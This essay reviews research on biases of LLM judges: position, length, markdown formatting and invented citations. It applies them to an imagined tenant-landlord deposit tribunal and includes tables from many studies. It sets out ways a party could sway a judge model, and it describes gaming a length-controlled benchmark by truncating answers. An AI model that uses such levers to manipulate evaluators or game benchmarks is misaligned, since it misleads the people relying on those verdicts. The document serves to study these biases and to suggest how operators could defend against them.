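| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 7.6 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 8.2 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 9.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 9.4 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.050 | 10.0 | – | – |
| GLM-5 | 0.052 | 10.4 | 9.6% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | 10.6 | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 11.4 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
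| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.058 | 11.6 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 16.6 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 18.8 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 25.0 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 38.4 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The favored position can't raise a party's win rate by more than the judge's flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the two texts swap places. Yet for nine of the 17 judges with both figures, doubling the bias on MT-Bench gives a gain larger than the flip rate. The doubled figure is almost zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, about 17 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 38 for Qwen 3 8B. The larger figures can't be right, since Qwen, for example, would have to turn 38 losses in 100 into wins while changing only 19 verdicts.

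Ties are the most likely explanation. The published formula is the absolute difference between one half and the probability that the first text wins, and it does not specify how to count ties. If a tie counts as a failure to win, a judge that declares many ties will appear biased even if it favors neither position. An unbiased judge that declared a tie in 10% of its verdicts would score 0.05, about the same as GPT-4.1-mini. Ties can also hide a real preference for the first text.

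The flip rate is safer to use, as an upper limit on the gain from position. On MT-Bench, the better position adds at most about 19 percentage points when Qwen is the judge, 12 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11 with GPT-5.4 and 4 with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are averages over many pairs, including some where one answer is clearly better, so the gain in a close case could be larger. The average flip rate rises from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's triples to 38%. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stay below 4% on both sets.

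Because the formula drops the sign, a party that has only this table cannot tell whether GPT-5.4 prefers the first text or the second.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two judges with the largest published biases, are also the two most repeatable, with scores of 0.992 and 0.988 out of 1 for agreement between runs. An operator who ran each case several times in the same order would see almost no variation and might conclude that the judges were reliable. Averaging those runs would not remove the bias, because each run favors the same position.

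Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built to reason at length, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. However, the researchers had switched off or tightly limited the built-in reasoning of such models to keep the judges comparable. A tribunal would presumably leave it on, and the results in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* suggest that the bias would then be smaller. The newest models in the table are from March 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

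### The model or the task

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks unremarkable in the table, with a bias of 0.041 and a flip rate of 12.3%. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) got a very different result from the same model in *BayesJudge*. They asked it to compare machine-written summaries of news articles in both orders, and its answer depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in 1. The other 113 followed neither pattern.

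The table of these counts does not include the total number of pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe a sample of 1,000 pairs for their main experiments, ten from each of 100 articles, and they used 800 to fit their model and 200 to test it. Since 908 is more than 800, the counts must cover more than the fitting set. If the total is 1,000, as seems likely, Haiku's flip rate was 91%, and being placed second gave a text an advantage of about 79 points.

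| Judge, on the news summaries | Order-dependent pairs | First both times | Second both times | Gain from second place, if the total is 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | about 79 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | about 25 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | about 3 points |

Zhang and colleagues also estimate the position effect as a constant shift in the log-odds. For Haiku, the odds are about 110 to 1 in favor of the second text when the two texts are equally good, excluding ties. A text that would win 99 times in 100 on the merits would have only about an even chance if it came first.

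The bias depends partly on the model, because three models given the same pairs and the same prompt differed enormously. It also depends on something else, because Haiku's flip rate was 12% in one study and apparently 91% in the other. The two studies used different texts and different prompts. Zhang and colleagues told the judge to output only a single letter, while Norman and colleagues' records include written reasoning with each verdict. A model that has to answer at once may default to one position when two summaries seem about equally good. This guess could easily be tested by having Haiku give reasons before it judges the same summaries.

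GPT-4o-mini did not consistently favor one position. It strongly favored the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* the first answer won the majority of its repeated verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. If the answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?* appeared in only one order, the first answers may have won partly because they were better, so the contradiction is less certain than it looks.

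Shi and colleagues found similar shifts when they tested the same judges on MT-Bench and DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference on MT-Bench (+0.01) but leaned toward the second text on DevBench (+0.22). GPT-4 went from +0.02 to −0.13, toward the first text. GPT-4o stayed at −0.12 on both. The difference in tasks may not be the only cause, because the judges could declare a tie on DevBench but not on MT-Bench.

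A tribunal can therefore learn little about position bias in its own cases from a published figure for its model. It would have to measure the bias with its own prompt, on the kind of disputes it hears. A party would need the same information but rarely has the prompt.

### The order of options in a scoring rubric

Pointwise scoring avoids the effect of submission order, but the prompt often contains a rubric that lists the possible scores and describes each one, and the order of that list can also matter. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with six judges whose weights are public. They arranged a list of five scores in ten different orders, so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge influenced only by the text would then pick each position 20% of the time.

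On summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B picked the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Each score appeared in every position, so a preference for a particular number, such as 4, cannot explain the pattern. The list format does not seem to be responsible either, since the bias grew by about a fifth when the researchers wrote the same rubric as prose.

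When one prompt asked the judges to score several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, their order also affected the scores. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests. Moving a criterion changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

Such shifts can change the winner even when the same rubric is used for both texts. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ranked four candidate texts per prompt, once with the usual order of scores and once with the average over ten orders. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the data. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased of the six judges, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts, so much of the change comes from instability in individual scores rather than a consistent bias. A party could gain little from this, because the operator writes the rubric and neither the tenant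 nor the landlord can tell which order would suit their case.

### Who decides which submission comes first

In most procedures the claimant files first and the respondent answers, but the operator's software does not have to keep that order in the prompt. It might put the claimant first in every case, order the texts by time of filing, or choose the order at random. The parties would not normally see the prompt template.

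If the template orders the parties' texts by role, a party can change its position only by changing its role. A landlord who expects a claim for the deposit could first file a claim for the burned carpet and become the claimant. This is possible in some disputes, but it costs a filing fee and may put the burden of proof on the landlord, which would probably matter more than a few points of position bias.

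Time of filing is easier to control. Suppose a platform asks both sides to upload their submissions by Friday and lists them in the order they arrive. A party that wants first place uploads on Monday, and one that wants second place waits until Friday evening. This costs nothing and takes no skill, so it would fully count as a simple lever. If the judge had GPT-5.4's flip rate on MT-Bench, the better place would be worth at most 11.4 points, or about $137 of the $1,200. The party would still have to know which place the judge favors, and if both parties knew, they would compete to upload first or last.

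Many procedures also allow a reply, which puts the claimant's text both before and after the respondent's. The studies of position bias compare two texts that each appear once, so they don't show whether the claimant benefits more from going first or from going last. An operator could judge every case in both orders so that position favors neither party, or could at least ignore upload times when ordering the texts so that the parties can't choose their positions.

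## Favoring longer and more heavily formatted text

An operator can stop the parties from choosing where their submissions appear in the prompt, but each party still controls the length and formatting of its own submission. Length bias is hard to measure because a longer text usually differs from a shorter one in other ways too.

Suppose the tenant expands the four-sentence submission about the deposit to two pages. The longer version probably contains more information, such as the dates of the photographs, and may add arguments, such as that $900 is too much for a worn carpet. It also usually needs headings or a numbered list, which four sentences do not. The judge model should give credit for the new information, and for the new argument if it is sound. It should give none for the extra words themselves and little for the headings. An experiment in which length, information, arguments and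 formatting all increase together cannot distinguish bias from good judgment.

### Early tests

Zheng and colleagues padded lists with reworded copies of their items, which came close to varying the word count alone. The judges always rated identical answers as ties, so those that preferred the padded lists were not choosing at random whenever the content was equal. But a list that grows from five items to ten also appears to make more points, so a judge that counted items instead of words would also have preferred the padded lists. GPT-4 rarely preferred them, which made length bias look like a problem of weaker models.

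GPT-4 did worse on ordinary text. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had a small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict that changed with the order as a draw. GPT-4 favored the longer answer more as the difference in length grew, and chose it almost every time when the difference was large. The pattern varied between prompts, so no single per-word correction would fit all three.

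The longer travel posts may simply have been better. To check this, Saito and colleagues turned to a set of conversations in which people had already marked the more helpful of two assistants, and they defined the bias as

length bias = judge's error rate when people preferred the shorter text − its error rate when people preferred the longer text

where an error is any disagreement with the human choice. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. Both made far more errors when people had preferred the shorter text.

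A positive score does not prove bias, though. Suppose the longer text is truly better in 60% of pairs, and people mislabel 20% of all pairs at random. A flawless judge would then disagree with 27% of the votes for shorter text but only 14% of the votes for longer text, because a larger share of the votes for shorter text are mistakes. That difference gives it a score of +0.13. GPT-4's score is well above that, so random labeling errors probably explain only part of it.

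The direction of length bias can also depend on the task. Saito and colleagues cite an experiment on summaries in which GPT-4 preferred the short ones, mainly when it scored them one at a time.

### The length-controlled win rate

An experiment on AlpacaEval, a popular test of chatbots, showed how easily a developer could exploit the bias. In the test, a judge model based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline chatbot. The test's designers had randomized the order of the answers but had not controlled for length, because human graders also seemed to prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) added one sentence to the chatbots' prompts, asking them either to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information or to give as much detail as possible.

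| Chatbot | Win rate, concise | Win rate, no instruction | Win rate, detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (also the baseline) | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

A tenant could easily type the same sentence into whatever chatbot drafts the submission. The request for detail multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.8 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.7 for Claude 2.1, roughly as expected if length shifts the log-odds by a constant amount. The factor was only about 1.1 for Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, perhaps because its extra detail added little of value. The detailed answers presumably contained more information, so part of the gain may be deserved.

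Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if both chatbots' answers had the same length. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

chance that chatbot m beats baseline b = σ(θₘ − θ_b + φ × tanh(d ÷ s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ)

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. The θ terms stand for the general quality of the two chatbots. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ, which may affect one chatbot more than the other.

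The middle term accounts for length. The difference in length between the two answers is d, and s is the standard deviation of such differences, so d ÷ s is the difference measured in standard deviations. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so the formula gives more weight to the first hundred extra words than to the fifth hundred. The number φ is how strongly length affects the verdict, and the researchers estimated it separately for each chatbot. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

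With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when detailed. The corrected ranking of chatbots also correlated better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers (0.98, up from 0.94).

The correction created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a chatbot's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The formula would then attribute the losses to brevity. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected rate was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

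A tribunal could not easily use this method. Estimating φ requires hundreds of comparisons, and a dispute involves only one. The formula also removes the whole effect of length, including any advantage the longer text gained by being more informative.

### Longer arguments in a debate

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the effect of length in a setting much closer to a dispute. Two AI debaters argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read, just as a tribunal cannot inspect the carpet. Debaters who revised their arguments after criticism had won more often but also written more, so the researchers could not tell whether quality or length was responsible.

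Khan and colleagues ran a tournament over 291 questions with six debaters, built from Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo and told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. The debaters' ratings, calculated much like chess ratings, rose clearly with the word count. Khan and colleagues concluded that the judge preferred longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones.

This is good evidence that a party allowed more words does better, but weaker evidence of length bias, because a 300-word argument can quote more of the story and answer more of the opponent's claims. The researchers did not try to separate the effect of length from the effect of this extra content. In their main experiments, they asked for 100-word arguments and rejected any shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

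### Words or information

Some of what looks like a preference for length may be a preference for information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis that splits an answer's success into its desirability, which is independent of length, and its "information mass", which depends on length and is measured by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the question). The analysis attributes the success of longer answers mainly to their greater information mass. If that is right, a party should gain little by repeating an earlier paragraph, because repeated text is easy to predict.

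Rewarding information can still be a mistake if the information is false. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare answers to questions about images. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly said that the name was not visible, and the other gave an invented name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge picked the invented name, although the same model correctly answered that the image did not show a name when it was given the question directly.

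To measure this, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. They then compared how often a judge agreed with people when people had preferred the more informative answer and when they had preferred the other. On one benchmark, GPT-4o as judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time in the first case and 26.3% in the second, a gap of 59 percentage points. Splitting the same data by length gave a gap of 33 points. When they kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the informativeness gap shrank to 45 points, so length did not explain most of it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the informativeness gap fell from 41 points to 34.

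Mislabeled pairs can produce these gaps without any bias, which is also a weakness of Saito and colleagues' formula. But mislabeling seems unlikely to explain an accuracy of 26%, which is far worse than guessing. Commonly used prompts also ask judges to consider depth and level of detail.

The gap grew by up to 18.6 points when the judges did not get the image. A judge model in a deposit dispute is often in that situation, because it has two accounts of a carpet and little means of checking either. If it behaves like these judges, a landlord who writes that the burn was four inches across and just left of the window may seem more credible than one who only mentions a burn, whether or not the detail is true. Inventing details is riskier than padding, because the tenant may have a photograph that disproves them.

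### Padding without new facts

Soumik's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of padding. It used 50 questions on math, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short and an expanded version of each answer and was told not to add facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, about 2.8 times as many. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie.

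Soumik used another 25 pairs to test whether the judges recognize real completeness. For each pair, Soumik cut off a thorough answer (485 words on average) after about 40% of its length.

| Judge | Length score | Chance of an even case with the longer text | Chose complete over truncated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 72% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 70% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 62% | 100% |
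| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 48% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 44% | 100% |

The length score is the signed bias score, and the third column splits ties evenly. One of the paper's summary claims is still that all five models prefer concise text, but it comes from the earlier tally by position, and the figures above replace it.

A preference for the first text cannot fully explain the two highest scores, those of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longer text came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so a judge that always picked the first text would score 34/50 − 16/50, or +0.36, and both models scored higher. A strong preference for the first text could in principle explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's +0.24, although that model showed almost no such preference on identical texts.

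In the other 16 pairs, the text meant as the expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted votes for whichever text was longer, so about a third of the data does not test padding as intended.

The truncated pairs are weak evidence about the three judges that favored length, since a judge that only counted words would pass this test too. They are more informative about GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which didn't favor padding but did choose the longer text when it had more content. A party before such a judge gains nothing from filler but would lose badly by leaving out something important.

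The results also depend on the prompt. When Soumik required the judges to reason step by step, their average score rose from +0.18 to +0.30. GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude Sonnet 4 from −0.12 to +0.06. Adding a rubric and showing each pair in both orders brought the average to +0.33, and all five judges favored the longer text. The rubric's criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, and padded text may look better on both. With only 50 pairs, the change for any single judge could be partly chance. Still, a tribunal would almost certainly ask for reasons and might well supply criteria, so the scores from the simple prompt may understate how much padding would help in a real dispute.

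Soumik ran these experiments between April and June 2025. The judges are now several generations old, and newer models may not have the same biases.

Among reward models, which score text to train chatbots, the preference for longer text seems to have reversed over time. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on solutions to school math problems, using rewrites at least two to three times as long as the originals. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the longer one and 49.5% when it was the shorter one. The four newer models were 7.5 to 25 percentage points more accurate when the correct solution was the shorter one. Math may be a special case, because a solution has a definite end and further explanation adds little.

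### Why 21 judges seem to have no length bias

Norman and colleagues tested much newer judges and found near-zero correlations between length and verdict. They concluded that length bias is no longer a major concern with ordinary pairwise prompts.

Values this low are hard to believe. The judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested chose the longer text 64.9% of the time. If one records only which text is longer, that rate gives a correlation of 2 × 0.649 − 1, or about 0.30, while a correlation of 0.01 corresponds to choosing the longer text only 50.5% of the time.

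The values are also clustered more tightly near zero than chance should allow. With 2,391 pairs, a judge whose true correlation is zero would typically still show a correlation about 0.02 above or below zero. Yet all 21 published values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so their values should be somewhat similar, but that does not explain why they are all so near zero.

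A bookkeeping error could produce this pattern. Each pair appears in both orders, and the sign of the length difference has to change when the texts trade places. If it doesn't, a judge that picks the longer text both times counts once for length and once against it, and the two cancel. Only pairs whose verdict flips with the order would then affect the correlation. With a flip rate of about 10%, the correlations would typically differ from zero by about 0.006, which is close to the published values. This is only a conjecture, but it would be easy to check once the individual verdicts are available, and Norman and colleagues plan to release them.

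Even if calculated correctly, the measure can miss a real bias. If a judge's preference for long essays offsets its preference for short math answers, the measure shows no length preference. It also assumes that 600 extra words matter three times as much as 200, but the effect probably levels off. Norman and colleagues attribute the measure to Dubois and colleagues, but the formula for AlpacaEval has separate terms for the quality of the chatbots and the difficulty of the instruction, which a plain correlation lacks.

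They warn against applying the result to other settings. For example, their judges had little or no built-in reasoning, and in Soumik's test, asking for more reasoning strengthened the preference for length on average.

Length bias matters most to a party when the two answers being compared are equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken answers and found that every model preferred the longer answer in pairs that human raters had scored as ties. Such pairs made up only about 20% of the data, so the bias hardly affected the ranking of chatbots. It would still matter to the parties in a close case, even though a developer could reasonably ignore it.

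A test of padding on the judges of late 2026 would be worth more than any of these results.

### Headings, bullet points and bold type

Chatbots usually format their answers in markdown, a notation in which a number sign marks a heading, a hyphen marks a bullet point and double asterisks mark bold type.

*Style Outweighs Substance*, an earlier study by Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), suggested that presentation in general strongly influences judge models' verdicts. Judges compared chatbots' answers with those of a baseline, rated each comparison on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and gave an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with a chatbot's overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

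The correlation of 0.999 may only mean that the judges did not judge style separately and gave the better answer a better style score as well. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues altered all of their best chatbot's answers in one respect at a time and measured how much its score fell.

| Change to the answers | Share of the score lost |
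| --- | --- |
| Repetitive wording, without synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

Compressing an answer hurt the chatbot's results almost five times as much as putting a serious error in it. GPT-4o-mini compressed the answers under instructions to keep every factual claim, though extreme compression may have made some answers hard to follow. This small model was also the judge in this experiment, and a stronger one would probably have caught more of the errors.

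Neither experiment isolates formatting, since style also covers tone and word choice. Soumik isolated it with 50 pairs that present the same content once in markdown and once in plain prose. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and a positive score in the table means they favored markdown.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
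| All topics | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Math and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

Formatting affected four of the five judges more than padding did, and affected Llama about as much. With ties split evenly, a score of +0.76 raises the chance of winning an even case from 50% to 88%. Claude Sonnet 4, which leaned slightly against padding, strongly favored markdown.

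The preference was weakest for creative writing, where headings are out of place, and strong for factual questions. A submission about a deposit partly resembles both, because it tells a story and sets out facts and sums of money. The factual scores are probably the better guide, but each topic's score comes from only ten pairs of texts.

Some of this preference could be legitimate, because headings and lists can make a text easier to use. Soumik and a volunteer each chose which version they would rather read in 30 of the pairs, without knowing which would come first. One picked markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, an average of 57%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

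The human sample was only two people, one of whom designed the experiment. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance, which suggests that the choice was a matter of taste. The 57% human rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true rate could be as high as 70%. At that rate, Llama's preference would look ordinary, but the Gemini models' would still be far higher. The humans also saw the rendered formatting, whereas a language model reads the raw number signs and asterisks.

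### Padding and formatting as levers

Padding takes a party almost no effort, since a chatbot can turn one page into three in seconds, but the party may not know whether it will help. In Soumik's test of five judges with the simple prompt, padding would have raised a party's chance of winning an even case from 50% to about 59% on average if it did not know which judge it faced. The party would have gained 22 percentage points with Llama and lost 6 with Claude Sonnet 4, though that loss may be due to chance. Adding real detail or another sound argument is safer than adding filler, although experiments with legal arguments are still needed to show how much the number of arguments matters.

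Adding formatting takes just as little effort, and the direction of its effect is more predictable. All five judges favored markdown overall, and their average score of +0.53 corresponds to a chance of about 77% that the formatted version wins an otherwise even case. A party therefore does not need to know which model the tribunal uses. The main risk is a combination of judge and text type like GPT-4o and creative writing, where plain prose did better.

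Either side can use length and formatting to its advantage, but a represented landlord will probably file a formatted submission out of habit, while a tenant who types a few paragraphs into a web form will not.

An operator can remove most of both advantages before the submissions reach the judge model. A word limit leaves less room for padding, although it does not make the submissions equally long. In the debates of Khan and colleagues, one argument could still be twice as long as another. A low limit may also force a party with a complicated case to leave out something important, and the truncated answers suggest that this would badly hurt its chances.

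A plain-text form prevents differences in formatting only if the software also deletes markdown symbols. Otherwise, a party can type number signs and asterisks into any text box, and the judge model will read them as headings and bold type. A form with fixed questions, such as what the damage was and what the repair cost, would give both sides the same headings in the same order.

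## Favoring citations, credentials and prestigious names

Even a form with fixed questions lets a party type a source or a job title into its answers. Suppose the landlord writes that nobody can repair a burned carpet, so it had to be replaced. The landlord could try to add weight to this sentence in several ways:

- cite a real book about carpet manufacture that does not discuss burns
- cite a study that does not exist
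- claim to be a certified flooring inspector
- attribute the statement to a famous university instead of a local college

A judge model has an authority bias if such an addition raises the landlord's chance of winning by more than it supports the statement.

Giving some weight to a source is reasonable. The judge cannot examine the carpet, and a report from an independent inspector is better evidence than the landlord's opinion, because the inspector knows more about carpets and has less to gain. But the source has to exist and support the claim, and its author has to be in a position to know. A judge model without a search tool can compare a citation only with what it learned in training, so it cannot check whether the source supports the claim unless the party attaches a copy.

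Models seem to give weight to almost any source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, so the models could not know which was right. All 13 preferred a fact with a source to one marked as having no source, even when the source was a social media user with a random name. When both facts had sources, 11 of the 13 favored government agencies and newspapers over individuals, which most people would consider sensible. But repeating the less credible source's fact could reverse this preference, even though repetition adds no evidence.

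### Early tests with added references

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen, Chen and colleagues found that superficial changes to answers can sway both human and model judges, to varying degrees. Ye, Wang and colleagues, in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), credit that work with showing that invented citations can make model judges less accurate. They also tested six model judges on 150 pairs of answers. They had a language model add an invented citation to one answer in each pair, then counted how often the verdict stayed the same. To account for verdicts that change by chance, they had the judges repeat comparisons with nothing altered.

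| Judge | Same verdict when repeated | Same verdict after an invented citation | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 points |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 points |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 points |
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |

With 150 pairs, a difference below about 7 points could be due to chance, so the test found a clear effect in four of the six judges. Book references and quotations changed more verdicts than web addresses did.

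The measure counts every changed verdict, including any that went against the answer with the citation. In the cases Ye and colleagues describe, the judge openly favored answers because of their citations, but the table does not show how often that happened.

Added references can also lower a score. Feuer and colleagues tried to raise the score GPT-4o-mini gave a chatbot by adding references to the chatbot's answers. In one version, they appended real references on the general topic of the question, such as cybersecurity or web development. In the other, they chose five to seven references to match what GPT-4 had answered and spread them through the text in a formal academic style. The score fell by 49% with the appended list and 48% with the references in the text. GPT-4o-mini's explanations often listed the "unnecessary" references as a reason for the lower score. In the main experiment,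 which used a different chatbot, an important factual error lowered the score by only 13%.

The experiment shows that adding more references does not always help, but they would not necessarily hurt a legal submission. Many of the benchmark's questions are about programming and other technical tasks, and someone who wants working code has little use for references. The benchmark's standard prompt also includes an instruction to value concise answers. Readers expect citations in a legal submission, so a judge would have less reason to find them out of place.

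### Citations on true and false claims

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) presents AuthorityBench, the largest experiment on this question. It contains 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, roughly half of them true. Khurana and colleagues presented the claims with real citations, with invented citations and with none. They tested three small models on the full set and four others on a sample of 15,000 prompts.

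A separate model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct answer and the details of the source, and marked each reply as a hallucination or not. Khurana and colleagues interpret a hallucination about a true claim as a denial of the fact. A hallucination about a false claim would normally mean that the model accepted the falsehood.

| Model | Error on true claims with an invented citation | Change from no citation | Effect of an invented citation on false claims |
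| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 points | Less error |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 points | Less error |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 points | Less error |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 points | More error |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 points | More error |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 points | More error |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 points | No clear change |

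Invented citations made all seven models less accurate about true claims. On false claims, error fell by 6.5 to 13.9 points in three models and rose by up to 4.6 points in three others.

The top three rows make sense if a citation makes these models more likely to reject the claim it accompanies, whether true or false. That would raise their error on true claims and lower it on false ones. This tendency cannot explain the results for the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, which did worse on both kinds of claim.

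Taken at face value, these results should discourage a party from inventing a source. If the landlord's statement is true, an invented citation makes all seven models more likely to reject it. If the statement is false, the citation makes three models more likely to reject it and three others more likely to accept it, the latter by less than 5 points. Even real citations raised the error on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points.

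However, Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate on true claims about general knowledge was 77% with an invented citation, and it is hard to believe that the model denied three quarters of a set of facts from Wikipedia. The grader had the details of the source, so it may have marked some replies as hallucinations for repeating an invented source, even though they accepted the claim. Reading a sample of the replies would settle this. Two researchers labeled 1,500 replies, but the published agreement of 90.7% seems to be with each other, not with the grader.

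Error on false claims fell in three models, and this is the stronger evidence that citations can backfire. If the grader counted repeated inventions as errors, that would have raised the error on these claims, so it cannot explain the fall.

Legal claims were the least affected, and for many models the change was not statistically significant. The citation's field also mattered. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with a legal citation and 35.7% of those with a citation from another field. A tenant who cites a housing statute is therefore less likely to arouse suspicion than one who cites a chemistry journal on the durability of nylon.

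The prestige of the journal had almost no effect. Khurana and colleagues sorted the venues into four tiers, and error rates differed between tiers by at most 3.7 points in any model and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige. The wording of the citation mattered more. Beginning a sentence with "According to" and the source was among the two most harmful formats in five of the seven models, while giving only an author's name and a year was the least harmful in six.

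These findings concern a model that assesses a single claim. A judge model in a dispute compares two submissions, and a mildly suspicious citation may still look better than no support at all. A model may also have learned facts from Wikipedia in training and can detect when a citation is attached to one of them, but its training did not cover the landlord's carpet. The rise in error on true claims may therefore be much smaller in a dispute, or absent.

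### A cited answer against an uncited one

A more recent experiment is closer to a dispute because the judge has to choose. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, took 500 questions about common misconceptions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had a language model add invented citations and academic language to the wrong answers. For comparison, the table also includes their test of confident wording, which used questions from the same source and wrong answers that claimed complete certainty without citations.

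| Judge | Correct verdicts, wrong answer has invented citations | Correct verdicts, wrong answer claims certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% |

Gemma performed no better than chance when faced with the invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate rose from about 1% to about 20%.

Yin and colleagues did not test the original answers, so the exact effect of the citations is unknown. The instructions for both tests also required the correct answers to sound casual or hesitant, which would have lost them some votes even without any citations. But confident wording had little effect under similar conditions, which suggests that the citations and academic language caused most of the loss.

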